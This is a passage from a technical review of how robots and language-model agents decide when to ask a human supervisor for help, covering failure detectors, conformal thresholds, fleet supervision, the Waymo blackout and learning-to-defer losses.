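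Another way to avoid the problem is to score observations instead of comparing actions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network that gradually turns an observation into random noise. Unfamiliar observations should produce noise with more extreme values than familiar ones, so the score is the squared length of the result. If successful runs passed the obstacle on both sides, observations from either route should get low scores.

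logpZO also avoids part of the house-number problem. In Glow, an image's likelihood depends on how ordinary its noise is and on how much the network stretches the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the stretching gave house numbers most of their advantage, and logpZO leaves it out. But when they tested a version of Glow that stretches the space equally for every image, house numbers still received higher likelihoods, so leaving out the stretching doesn't guarantee that logpZO avoids the problem.

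Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a sudden 10 cm camera shift, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy for the best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages are optimistic because a user would have to know in advance which score will do best in each setting. LogpZO came first in more than half of the simulated comparisons and took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, which samples 256 plans, took 1.45 seconds.

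Unfamiliar conditions caused many false alarms on the real robot. It had to fold a crumpled towel while a spatula lay nearby, or wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most scores flagged nearly every run in some of these tests, including successful runs. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and might deserve a warning. They also tried setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions, but conditions are no longer entirely new once such runs have been collected. They left out ensembles because ensembles take more computation and because an earlier study had found random network distillation better, so their results don't settle the dispute with Laskey.

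FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines novelty with entropy to reduce such false alarms. It raises an alarm only if random network distillation marks the recent observations as unfamiliar and the entropy of the planned actions is also high. The results below are averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Alarm times are given as a share of the maximum run length and cover only the failures that each method caught.

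| Method | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 78% | 30% |
| Entropy alone | 74% | 25% |
| Novelty alone | 67% | 18% |
| LogpZO | 69% | 35% |
| STAC | 68% | 42% |

FIPER did best overall, but logpZO was slightly more accurate on the block-sorting task, and entropy alone was just as accurate as FIPER on the stacking and PushT tasks. Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on these same tasks, so all the figures may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

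Entropy has a mixed record across studies. In Lee and Har's simulated tests it averaged an AUROC of 0.843, ahead of novelty and close to PFD, but on their real robot it came last with 0.716. Keller and colleagues found it poor for choosing which starting situations to hand over, with a score of 0.29. Entropy may work better for detecting trouble during a run than for predicting it from the first image.

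In FIPER's tests, requiring both signals to raise an alarm caught 91% of failures and avoided false alarms in 65% of successful runs. When either signal could raise the alarm at the same thresholds, the system caught every failure but avoided false alarms in only 5% of successful runs. With stricter thresholds, the either-signal version caught 93% of failures and avoided false alarms in 43% of successful runs.

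Because FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high, it would miss a failure like the one at the junction. The state would be new, but a policy that confidently planned to steer right would have low entropy. FIPER's 91% suggests that such failures were uncommon in these five tasks, where the changes were things like new block sizes or a twisted rope. Römer and colleagues recommend letting either signal raise the alarm when a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive.

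## Where to set the threshold and how many requests a supervisor can answer

Every score needs a threshold, which developers choose by hand, from a limit on the number of requests, or from held-out examples. In FIPER's tests, stricter thresholds prevented many false alarms without any change to the scores.

### Tuning by hand and setting a budget

Tuning a threshold by hand means trying values until the system asks for help about as often as seems reasonable. A value that works in one setting is a poor guide to the right value in another. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 0.06 for the disagreement among three networks on a simulated arm, but 0.005 for the spread of three sampled actions on a real one. The second value was close to the average spread on the training data, so a threshold of 0.06 would probably have produced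 almost no requests on the real arm.

In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor avoids this guesswork by setting a budget α, the share of steps on which interruptions are acceptable. The system then puts the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of all the states the policy has visited, so that a share α of those scores exceed it. With 1,000 past scores and an α of 1%, the ten highest scores lie above the threshold.

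In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues set α to 1%, and the system switched to the supervisor on 1.15% of steps because of novelty and on 0.79% because of risk. Each rate is close to the 1% budget, but novelty and risk have separate thresholds, so together they can cause switches on up to about twice that share of steps. Hoque and colleagues suggest that α could also change over time. It might be lower at night, when few operators are available, and higher in training than in deployment.

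A budget fixes how often the system asks, however good the policy is. If 5% of states are risky and the system asks in 1% of states, it misses at least four out of five risky states. If the policy never fails, every request is a false alarm. The system also stays within its budget only while new states score much like earlier ones. A robot that moves to an unfamiliar building might exceed its novelty threshold at nearly every step.

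### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out examples so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. Several failure detectors, including SAFE, use it to limit false alarms. Suppose a developer has nine successful runs that played no part in training the detector, and their highest risk scores are

0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52

The developer wants false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs. With N held-out scores and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the score at position

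⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.38. If a tenth successful run comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.38 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20%.

This 20% is an average over all the sets of nine runs that the developer might have collected. With only nine runs, there is about a one in five chance that the threshold's true false alarm rate is above 30%, and using more held-out runs lowers that chance.

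The calculation uses no failed runs, so it does not limit how many failures the detector will miss. Even a detector that output random numbers would meet the target. It would raise false alarms in 20% of successful runs and catch only 20% of failures.

### Asking when more than one option survives

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to limit wrong actions instead of false alarms. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model plan what a robot should do next. For example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo then works as follows:

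1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, as in a multiple-choice test.
3. The system discards every option whose probability is below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from held-out instructions for which a person has marked the correct option. Each instruction's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that option. Suppose there are nine such instructions, and the model gave their correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. For a target of 80% correct, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal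 bowl 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.70 and 0.20, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

For a target of 90%, the cut-off drops to 0.15, and the robot asks in the second case too. For 95%, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot can't discard any option and always asks. A 95% target needs at least 19 held-out examples. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single decisions and four hours for sequences of decisions. They also made the cut-off slightly more cautious, so that 99% of possible held-out sets would give a cut-off that meets the target.

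The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off then makes the system ask for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the plans were correct 87% of the time with both language models, PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E, and the system asked for help in 86% of cases with it, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

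When a real robot carried out PaLM-2L's plans in the kitchen, it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, so the robot can still fail by dropping the bowl, for example. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene fully and that the person answers correctly.

### Why a policy's own actions can break the guarantee

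The ranking argument holds only if new cases are drawn independently from the same source as the held-out ones. A robot that makes several decisions in a row breaks this condition, because each action affects what it faces next. If it puts an object in the wrong place, the next scene may not resemble any held-out example. Even without this problem, a cut-off that gave an 85% chance of a correct choice at each step would give only a 44% chance of five correct choices in a row, if errors were independent.

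Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole run as one example, since runs are independent of each other even though the steps within a run are not. A run's confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step, so a run with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35 counts as 0.35. The system computes one cut-off from these values and applies it at every step of a new run.

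The held-out runs contain only correct actions. A new run stays in the same kind of states as long as the threshold never removes the correct option and the person picks it when asked. The guarantee therefore covers the run up to the first mistake, and it doesn't need to cover later steps because the run has already failed.

In a test with a real arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, KnowNo's target success rate was 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 runs and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs. A simpler rule, which kept the most probable options until their probabilities added up to a set total, asked on 72% of steps and in every run to reach the same planning success. KnowNo therefore saved the supervisor some effort, but a guarantee of success does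 not limit the number of requests.

This solution works less well for the policies in DAgger. A steering policy constantly makes small errors, so it never stays exactly on the supervisor's path. Detectors such as SAFE avoid that problem by using held-out runs of the policy itself, but their thresholds are valid only for that policy in those conditions, so the developer would need new held-out runs after every round of retraining.

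Changed conditions cause similar problems. In the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, standard methods usually missed their false alarm targets on unseen tasks. Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried adding their altered runs only to the held-out set, without changing the detector's training. On a real robot, this raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45 for π0 and made almost no difference for π0-FAST. More varied held-out runs may help, but someone has to guess in advance how conditions will change.

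### Adjusting to an expert who changes

Zhao and colleagues use the expert's answers during a run to keep adjusting the system's uncertainty. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action that the policy proposes, extending a distance q on either side. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the system updates q:

q_new = q + (γ/p)(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the permitted share of actions outside, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. The probability of getting an answer at that step is p, so less likely answers lead to larger adjustments. If the expert supplies no action, q stays the same.

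Suppose γ is 0.01, p is 0.2 and α is 0.1. An expert action outside the interval increases q by 0.045, and one inside reduces it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one action in ten falls outside. Over a long enough period, the share outside approaches α whatever the sequence of states and expert actions, so the guarantee holds even if new cases don't resemble old ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single robot run may be too short for the guarantee to mean much.

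The system asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a set limit. Zhao and colleagues chose that limit by hand, so the guarantee applies to the intervals and not to the number of requests or misses.

In a test of ConformalDAgger, a simulated arm had to put a cup where the expert wanted it. The expert volunteered an action on 20% of steps and, partway through, switched to a different place for the cup. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert help rose at once from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, it stayed near 30%, and the policy learned the new goal more slowly. LazyDAgger asked for more help than ConformalDAgger.

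Novelty and disagreement are unlikely to detect a change like this, because the cup, the table and the arm all look as they did in the demonstrations, and every network in the ensemble has learned the old goal. Only the expert's new actions show the change.

In a second test, a person taught a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, and its retrained policy made a clearer zigzag than the EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger policies did.

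ConformalDAgger did no better than EnsembleDAgger when the expert stayed the same or when the arm started from a new position. One likely reason is that q depends only on past answers, so it can reflect the policy's recent errors but not whether the next state is unfamiliar.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

All these thresholds treat each robot separately, as if a supervisor were always free. If 20 robots exceed their thresholds and only 10 people are available, the system also has to decide which robots to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

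Their best version puts robots in this order:

- Robots that are stuck and need a person to reset them.
- Robots whose networks disagree by more than a threshold.
- Robots that are likely to get stuck soon.

Early in training, supervisors leave stuck robots waiting and steer the other robots first, because the policy learns nothing from a reset and a bad policy would soon get stuck again.

Hoque and colleagues compare methods by return on human effort:

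(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. In the tests, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the unit of human time was 100 steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 1,000 tasks using 4,900 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 50, or 2.

They simulated a fleet of that size on three tasks: a two-legged robot walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. Trained networks stood in for the human supervisors. The best version completed more tasks than the alternatives on all three, with up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. Its advantage was smaller on the cube task, where the robots needed more resets than under other methods. That task was probably too hard for the policy, so resetting the robots promptly only gave them more chances to drop the cube.

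When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the best version still led, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the lead was small partly because a person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which makes the networks disagree even when the robot needs no help.

The simulation also makes supervisors more useful than they would be in practice. They switch between robots without delay, which sets L in the burden formula to zero, and they understand each robot's situation immediately. The robots also never interfere with each other.

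### When every car asks at once

A priority order decides which cars wait, but it doesn't increase the number of requests supervisors can answer. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help in 1% of minutes. If the cars ask independently, there are about 30 requests a minute, and the number rarely goes above 46. If the requests have a common cause, hundreds could arrive in a single minute even if the monthly average were the same. Neither a budget nor a conformal false alarm rate controls these surges, because both limit only the average.

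Waymo's driverless cars had this problem during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo had introduced confirmation checks for dark traffic lights as a precaution during early deployment, and it reports that they had worked in smaller outages, but this one affected nearly a third of the city. The cars coped at first, but a backlog of requests built up as the outage continued into the evening.

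Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Some accounts, such as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a Waymo spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve in person, and reported that a Waymo car had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

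The cars stopped for this long because they were waiting for a person to become available. Network delay is too short to be the cause, since Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds to its American centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October. Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staffing figure. If it still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover 57 to 64 cars.

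Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask and how long an answer takes. Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 agents can give 8,400 an hour. If 3,000 cars each ask twice an hour, they make 6,000 requests, and the agents have time to spare. If 800 of those cars then start asking six times an hour, the total rises to 9,200. After an hour at that rate, 800 requests are waiting, and the next car in the queue waits nearly six minutes. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their remote staff help.

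The blackout also shows the limits of treating robots as independent, as Fleet-DAgger does. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, pointed out that some stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Answering one car's request achieves nothing if the car in front can't move, so somebody has to work out which cars to free first.

Asking for help is less worthwhile when the queue is long. On a normal day, a confirmation check delays a car by a few seconds and may prevent a mistake. In the blackout, the same check could leave the car blocking a junction for minutes, so a car that could safely treat the light as a four-way stop should usually have gone ahead without asking. A rule that included the expected wait could adjust for this, unlike a fixed threshold.

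Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that the company can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars don't need to ask for help at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should work for power cuts, which Waymo can identify quickly, but an unfamiliar problem could still cause a surge of requests before anyone knows what to tell the cars. Jain said that Waymo can bring in more remote staff as demand rises, but the company didn't tell the hearing how many.

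## Whether a request comes in time and repays its cost

As the San Francisco blackout showed, the value of a request can fall while the risk stays the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that the quantity to estimate is the intervention advantage, which is how much better the outcome would be if the system intervened now than if it carried on. This advantage can be small in a risky state and large in a fairly safe one.

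### The learning-to-defer rule

Research on learning to defer studies models that can either answer a question themselves or pass it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as minimising

L(h, r) = E[ l(y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + l_sup(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here h is the policy, and r(x) is 1 if the system asks in state x and 0 if it doesn't. The correct answer is y, and the supervisor's answer is m. The loss l applies when the policy acts, and the loss l_sup, which can include a fee c for the supervisor's time, applies when the system asks.

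The choice in one state doesn't affect the loss in another, so the best rule picks the cheaper option in each state separately. Let A(x) be the policy's expected loss in state x and B(x) the supervisor's. Acting costs A(x) and asking costs B(x) + c, so the system should ask when

A(x) > B(x) + c

If B(x) is the same in every state, this reduces to a threshold on the policy's expected loss, and a good risk score is all the system needs. If the supervisor does much better in some states than in others, a risk threshold can go wrong. In this example, losses are probabilities of a wrong action, and a request costs as much as a 5% chance of one:

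| State | Policy's expected loss | Supervisor's expected loss | Total cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Don't ask |
| Faded lane markings | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Ask |

The fog is four times as risky as the faded markings, but the supervisor can hardly see through it either. Any risk threshold low enough to trigger a request at the faded markings also triggers a pointless one in the fog.

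For a robot, both expected losses have to cover the rest of the run. The supervisor's loss has to be counted from the state the robot will have reached when help arrives, so a slow answer or a late request raises B(x).

The request rule also affects what the policy should learn. If the supervisor handles one group of cases well, a policy with limited capacity should concentrate on the others. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 synthetic problems with two groups of cases and a supervisor who was good at one group. Training the classifier and the request rule together raised average accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over training a classifier alone and then comparing its confidence with the supervisor's.

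### Why training can miss the rule

Training can't minimise L directly, because a count of errors changes in jumps and gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Researchers replace it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A natural choice is the mixture-of-experts loss:

−(1 − g) log p_y + g · 1{m ≠ y}

Here p_y is the probability that the policy gives to the correct answer, and g is the probability of asking. The two terms use different scales. Once the policy's probabilities are correct, the first term averages to their entropy, so the system learns to ask when the entropy exceeds the supervisor's error rate. Suppose the policy gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time. The policy is wrong only 20% of the time, so it should act. But its entropy is 0.50 (with natural logarithms), above 0.30, so the system asks.

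In practice the loss can also fail in the opposite way, by producing a system that asks too rarely. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated supervisor who was always right about some kinds and guessed on the rest. When the supervisor knew fewer than eight kinds, the system almost never asked. The policy's loss on its training examples fell towards zero while the supervisor's stayed constant, so asking never looked worthwhile.

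Their own loss treats "ask" as one more possible answer:

−log p_y − 1{m = y} log p_ask

When this loss is at its minimum, each answer's score is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the supervisor is right. The score for asking is q/(1 + q). In the example, q is 0.7, so the policy's best answer scores 0.8/1.7, or 0.47, and asking scores 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, so the policy correctly acts instead of asking. The shared denominator never changes which score is higher, so this loss is consistent, which means that minimising it gives the optimal rule if there is enough data and the model is flexible enough.

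Real models are limited, so *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops losses that also have a guarantee when a restricted class of models contains a perfect solution.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a consistent loss can still train badly when there are several supervisors. Mozannar and Sontag's loss, extended to several supervisors, adds a term for each one who is right, so an example that four supervisors get right counts five times as much as one that they all get wrong. The scores also end up closer together. With three supervisors who are each right 70% of the time, the policy's 0.8 becomes a score of 0.26 and each supervisor's 0.7 becomes 0.23, which is half the gap there was with one supervisor. One earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring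 supervisor among those who were right, but this pushes down the others' scores and can stop the system from learning to use a rare specialist. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each supervisor's chance of being right separately. On pictures of clothing, this beat the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

The system may also have to choose what information to send with a request. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the surrogate loss for choosing a supervisor by the one for choosing the information can lead the system to select the wrong supervisor. Suppose consulting the first supervisor costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while consulting the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first supervisor without extra information. With exponential losses, however,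 the product gives the first supervisor a score of 2√(0.10 × 0.90), or 0.60, and the second a score of 0.40. The system picks the second because its score is lower, even though the first scores worse only because of the 0.90 cost of an option the system would never have used.

A supervisor's answers can be worth requesting even if they are inaccurate. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its bias adds 9 to its squared error and random variation adds 1, while the system's own forecast has a squared error of 6 and a request costs 2. Using the answer unchanged gives a total cost of 12 (9 + 1 + 2). Removing the bias reduces the total to 3, half the cost of not asking.

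### How long a failing run can still be saved

The rule needs B(x), the expected loss after asking, but a run normally reveals the result of only one choice. A simulator can reveal the others, because researchers can save its state and restart from there as often as they like. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks:

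1. They let the policy run as usual and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps.
2. They restored a saved state and applied one of two responses. "Continue" let the policy carry on, with small random disturbances to the arm. "Recover" ran a fixed script in which the arm froze, released anything it was holding, pulled back and settled, before the policy resumed.
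3. They let each branch run until it succeeded or reached the original limit of 220 steps, and ran at least four branches for each response.
4. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate was at least 50%. Success in exactly half of the branches wasn't enough.

In all, they recorded 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a set of tasks with altered scenes. Only 14 of these failed runs had any saved state, even an early one, that was recoverable by continuing. When the script was also available, 34 runs had a recoverable state. Whether a run can be recovered therefore depends on the available response as well as the state.

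The last recoverable state usually came early. Its median position was step 44 of 220 with "continue" and step 64 with the script. With "continue", it typically came 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before the robot dropped it, in runs where those events occurred. A monitor that requested help only after a visible mistake would often have been too late.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time of each monitor's alarm with the last state from which the run could still have been recovered by continuing. For every monitor, the alarm came after that state in more than half of the runs where they could make the comparison. An alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so the late alarms alone don't prove that the monitors were badly timed.

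The script did not help some policies. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by disturbing its movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 of 87 in another.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even a timely alarm may cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work this out for a system that stops the robot at each alarm, resets the scene and tries again. They use one reset as the unit of cost.

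A failed run needs a reset anyway, so catching it early saves only the remaining steps. A false alarm wastes a reset and requires a fresh attempt, though it does save the time the interrupted run would still have taken. Setting the total savings equal to the total waste gives the highest false alarm rate at which the monitor pays for itself:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c (T_f − t_d) / [1 + c (t_fa − T_s) + C]

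These are the inputs for OpenVLA-OFT with a simple monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has hardly moved:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failures the monitor catches | 0.879 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 |
| t_d | Average step of the alarm in a failed run | 133.0 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
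| T_s | Average natural length of the runs with false alarms | 116 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 |
| C | Cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.2972 |

The step cost comes from valuing a typical successful run of 97 steps at a tenth of a reset.

In 1,000 runs there are about 137 failures, and the monitor catches 121 of them. Each catch saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total of about 10.8 resets. Each false alarm adds 1 − 0.056 + 0.297, or 1.24, resets. The saving therefore offsets 8.7 false alarms among the 863 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 1.01%.

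The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, but on new runs the actual rate was 7.25%. That is about 63 false alarms, which wasted 78 resets, while the monitor saved 11. Overall, the monitor increased the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%. For π0.5, the monitor would have broken even at a false alarm rate of 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%.

With OpenVLA-OFT, a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false alarm rate of only about 3%. If the policy were less reliable and failed in half of all runs, with the other inputs unchanged, the simple monitor's break-even rate would rise only to about 3.5%, because a fresh attempt after a false alarm would often fail too.

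Standard tests did not reveal this problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test set, including detectors modelled on SAFE. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests across five measures of detection and timing, but using them did not cost less than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations.

Part of the explanation is that every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers compared only the early part of each run, the simple monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

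A deliberately reversed version of the simple monitor beat random alarms raised at the same rate on all four test sets, so beating random alarms does not prove that a monitor is useful. A fair test should therefore also include a system that never asks for help.

Responding to the same alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main test sets no monitor clearly beat never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms.

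These results come from simulation, and all 262 failures were timeouts that caused no damage. If each failure also did damage, and the monitor's alarms came early enough to prevent it, the simple monitor would be worth using, with the same inputs, once the damage per failure was equivalent to more than about 0.6 resets. A robot that handles glasses could easily do that much damage, while one that stacks wooden blocks probably wouldn't.

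Resetting a language-model agent can also take much less effort than resetting a robot. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts agents' unpromising runs and uses 15% to 20% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), despite a 5% false alarm rate. A second attempt may succeed by luck, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts.

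The study didn't include a human response. A person could do much better than a fixed script, but in the takeovers analysed in *Q-OIL*, people didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success. They also sometimes approached the task differently from the policy, such as by grasping an object from the other side, so a correction may not fit what the policy does when it regains control. Repairs designed for a particular policy look more promising. In *CheckVLA* (2026), a monitor that triggers a rewrite of the robot's remaining planned actions raised success under disturbances from 28.6% to 47.6%, with a harm rate of 2.8%.

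### When help spoils a run that would have succeeded

A false alarm in the reset model costs time, but the task still gets done eventually. With language-model agents, an unnecessary intervention can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the same tasks with and without interventions and measure three rates. The failure rate without interventions is p. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that they turn into failures. The change in the success rate is

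pr − (1 − p)d

Interventions therefore help only if p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps so far. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several facts, this made little difference when the agent was GLM-4.7, but undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%.

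Poor prediction wasn't the main reason. On the same questions, a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% with the trained predictor and 49% with interventions at random moments at the same rate. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, which often made an agent abandon a correct answer. Even intervening only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. Letting each agent try twice and keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, if there were a reliable way to tell which was better.

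Interventions helped slightly on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where the agents usually failed. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. At a failure rate of 89%, the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the clearest gain was 2.8 points. With the same recovery and disruption rates, an agent that failed half the time would have lost 22 points.

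Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before switching interventions on. The pilot requires few resources, but its estimates can be rough. At an 11% success rate, one pass through 50 tasks yields only five or six successes from which to estimate disruption. The interventions were also very simple, and neither gave the agent a correct answer, so a knowledgeable supervisor could have a much higher recovery rate.

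### Training a rule on the benefit of asking

A system can learn to predict the benefit of asking directly. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed language-model agents on ALFWorld to chosen points, then tried carrying on, handing over to an expert program, and quitting from each. Where a failure predictor gave a score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. No threshold could separate the two groups, because they were mixed across the whole scale. Better calibration wouldn't help either, because rescaling the scores doesn't change how they rank the cases.

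They then trained two request rules with the same inputs, model type and method of choosing thresholds. One learned to predict failure, and the other learned to predict the value of handing over. Compared with the best option, the average loss was 0.513 for the rule that predicted failure and 0.094 for the rule that predicted the value of handing over.

The advantage held when the supervisor was a language model, GPT-5.4, rather than an ideal expert. On 300 new tasks, a rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% of the time, and 37% of the tasks succeeded. A rule trained on the results of each option handed over 35% of the time, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

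A rule for requesting help can't achieve much if the help is weak. The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where "help" meant that the same model checked its own answer.

Collecting the training data took about twice as much computation as running the agents without trying the alternatives. For robots, the larger obstacle is that nobody can restore a physical scene exactly after a glass has broken. Developers could try different responses in simulation. They could also grant some requests at random and compare the results, but only where an unanswered request wouldn't cause serious harm.

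## Whether these measures work for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text. One that repairs software, for example, receives an instruction, writes a command to open a file, reads the result and writes its next command. The state is all the text so far, which can run to many thousands of words, and each action is a string. The supervisor may be the user who gave the instruction or a stronger model that costs more to run.

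Novelty is hard to measure for language-model agents. The training data are too large for a kernel density estimate, and almost every long text is new, so a score would have to pick out the few differences that matter. Action discrepancy is also hard to measure. The command to delete one folder may differ by a few characters from the command to delete a whole disk, and two commands with almost no words in common may do the same thing.

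### Unclear instructions and likely mistakes

If a user tells an agent to delete the old log files without saying what counts as old, the agent should ask the user, because a stronger model could only make a better guess. If the user has given an exact date but the agent keeps getting the command wrong, it should hand the step to the stronger model, since the user has already specified which files to delete.

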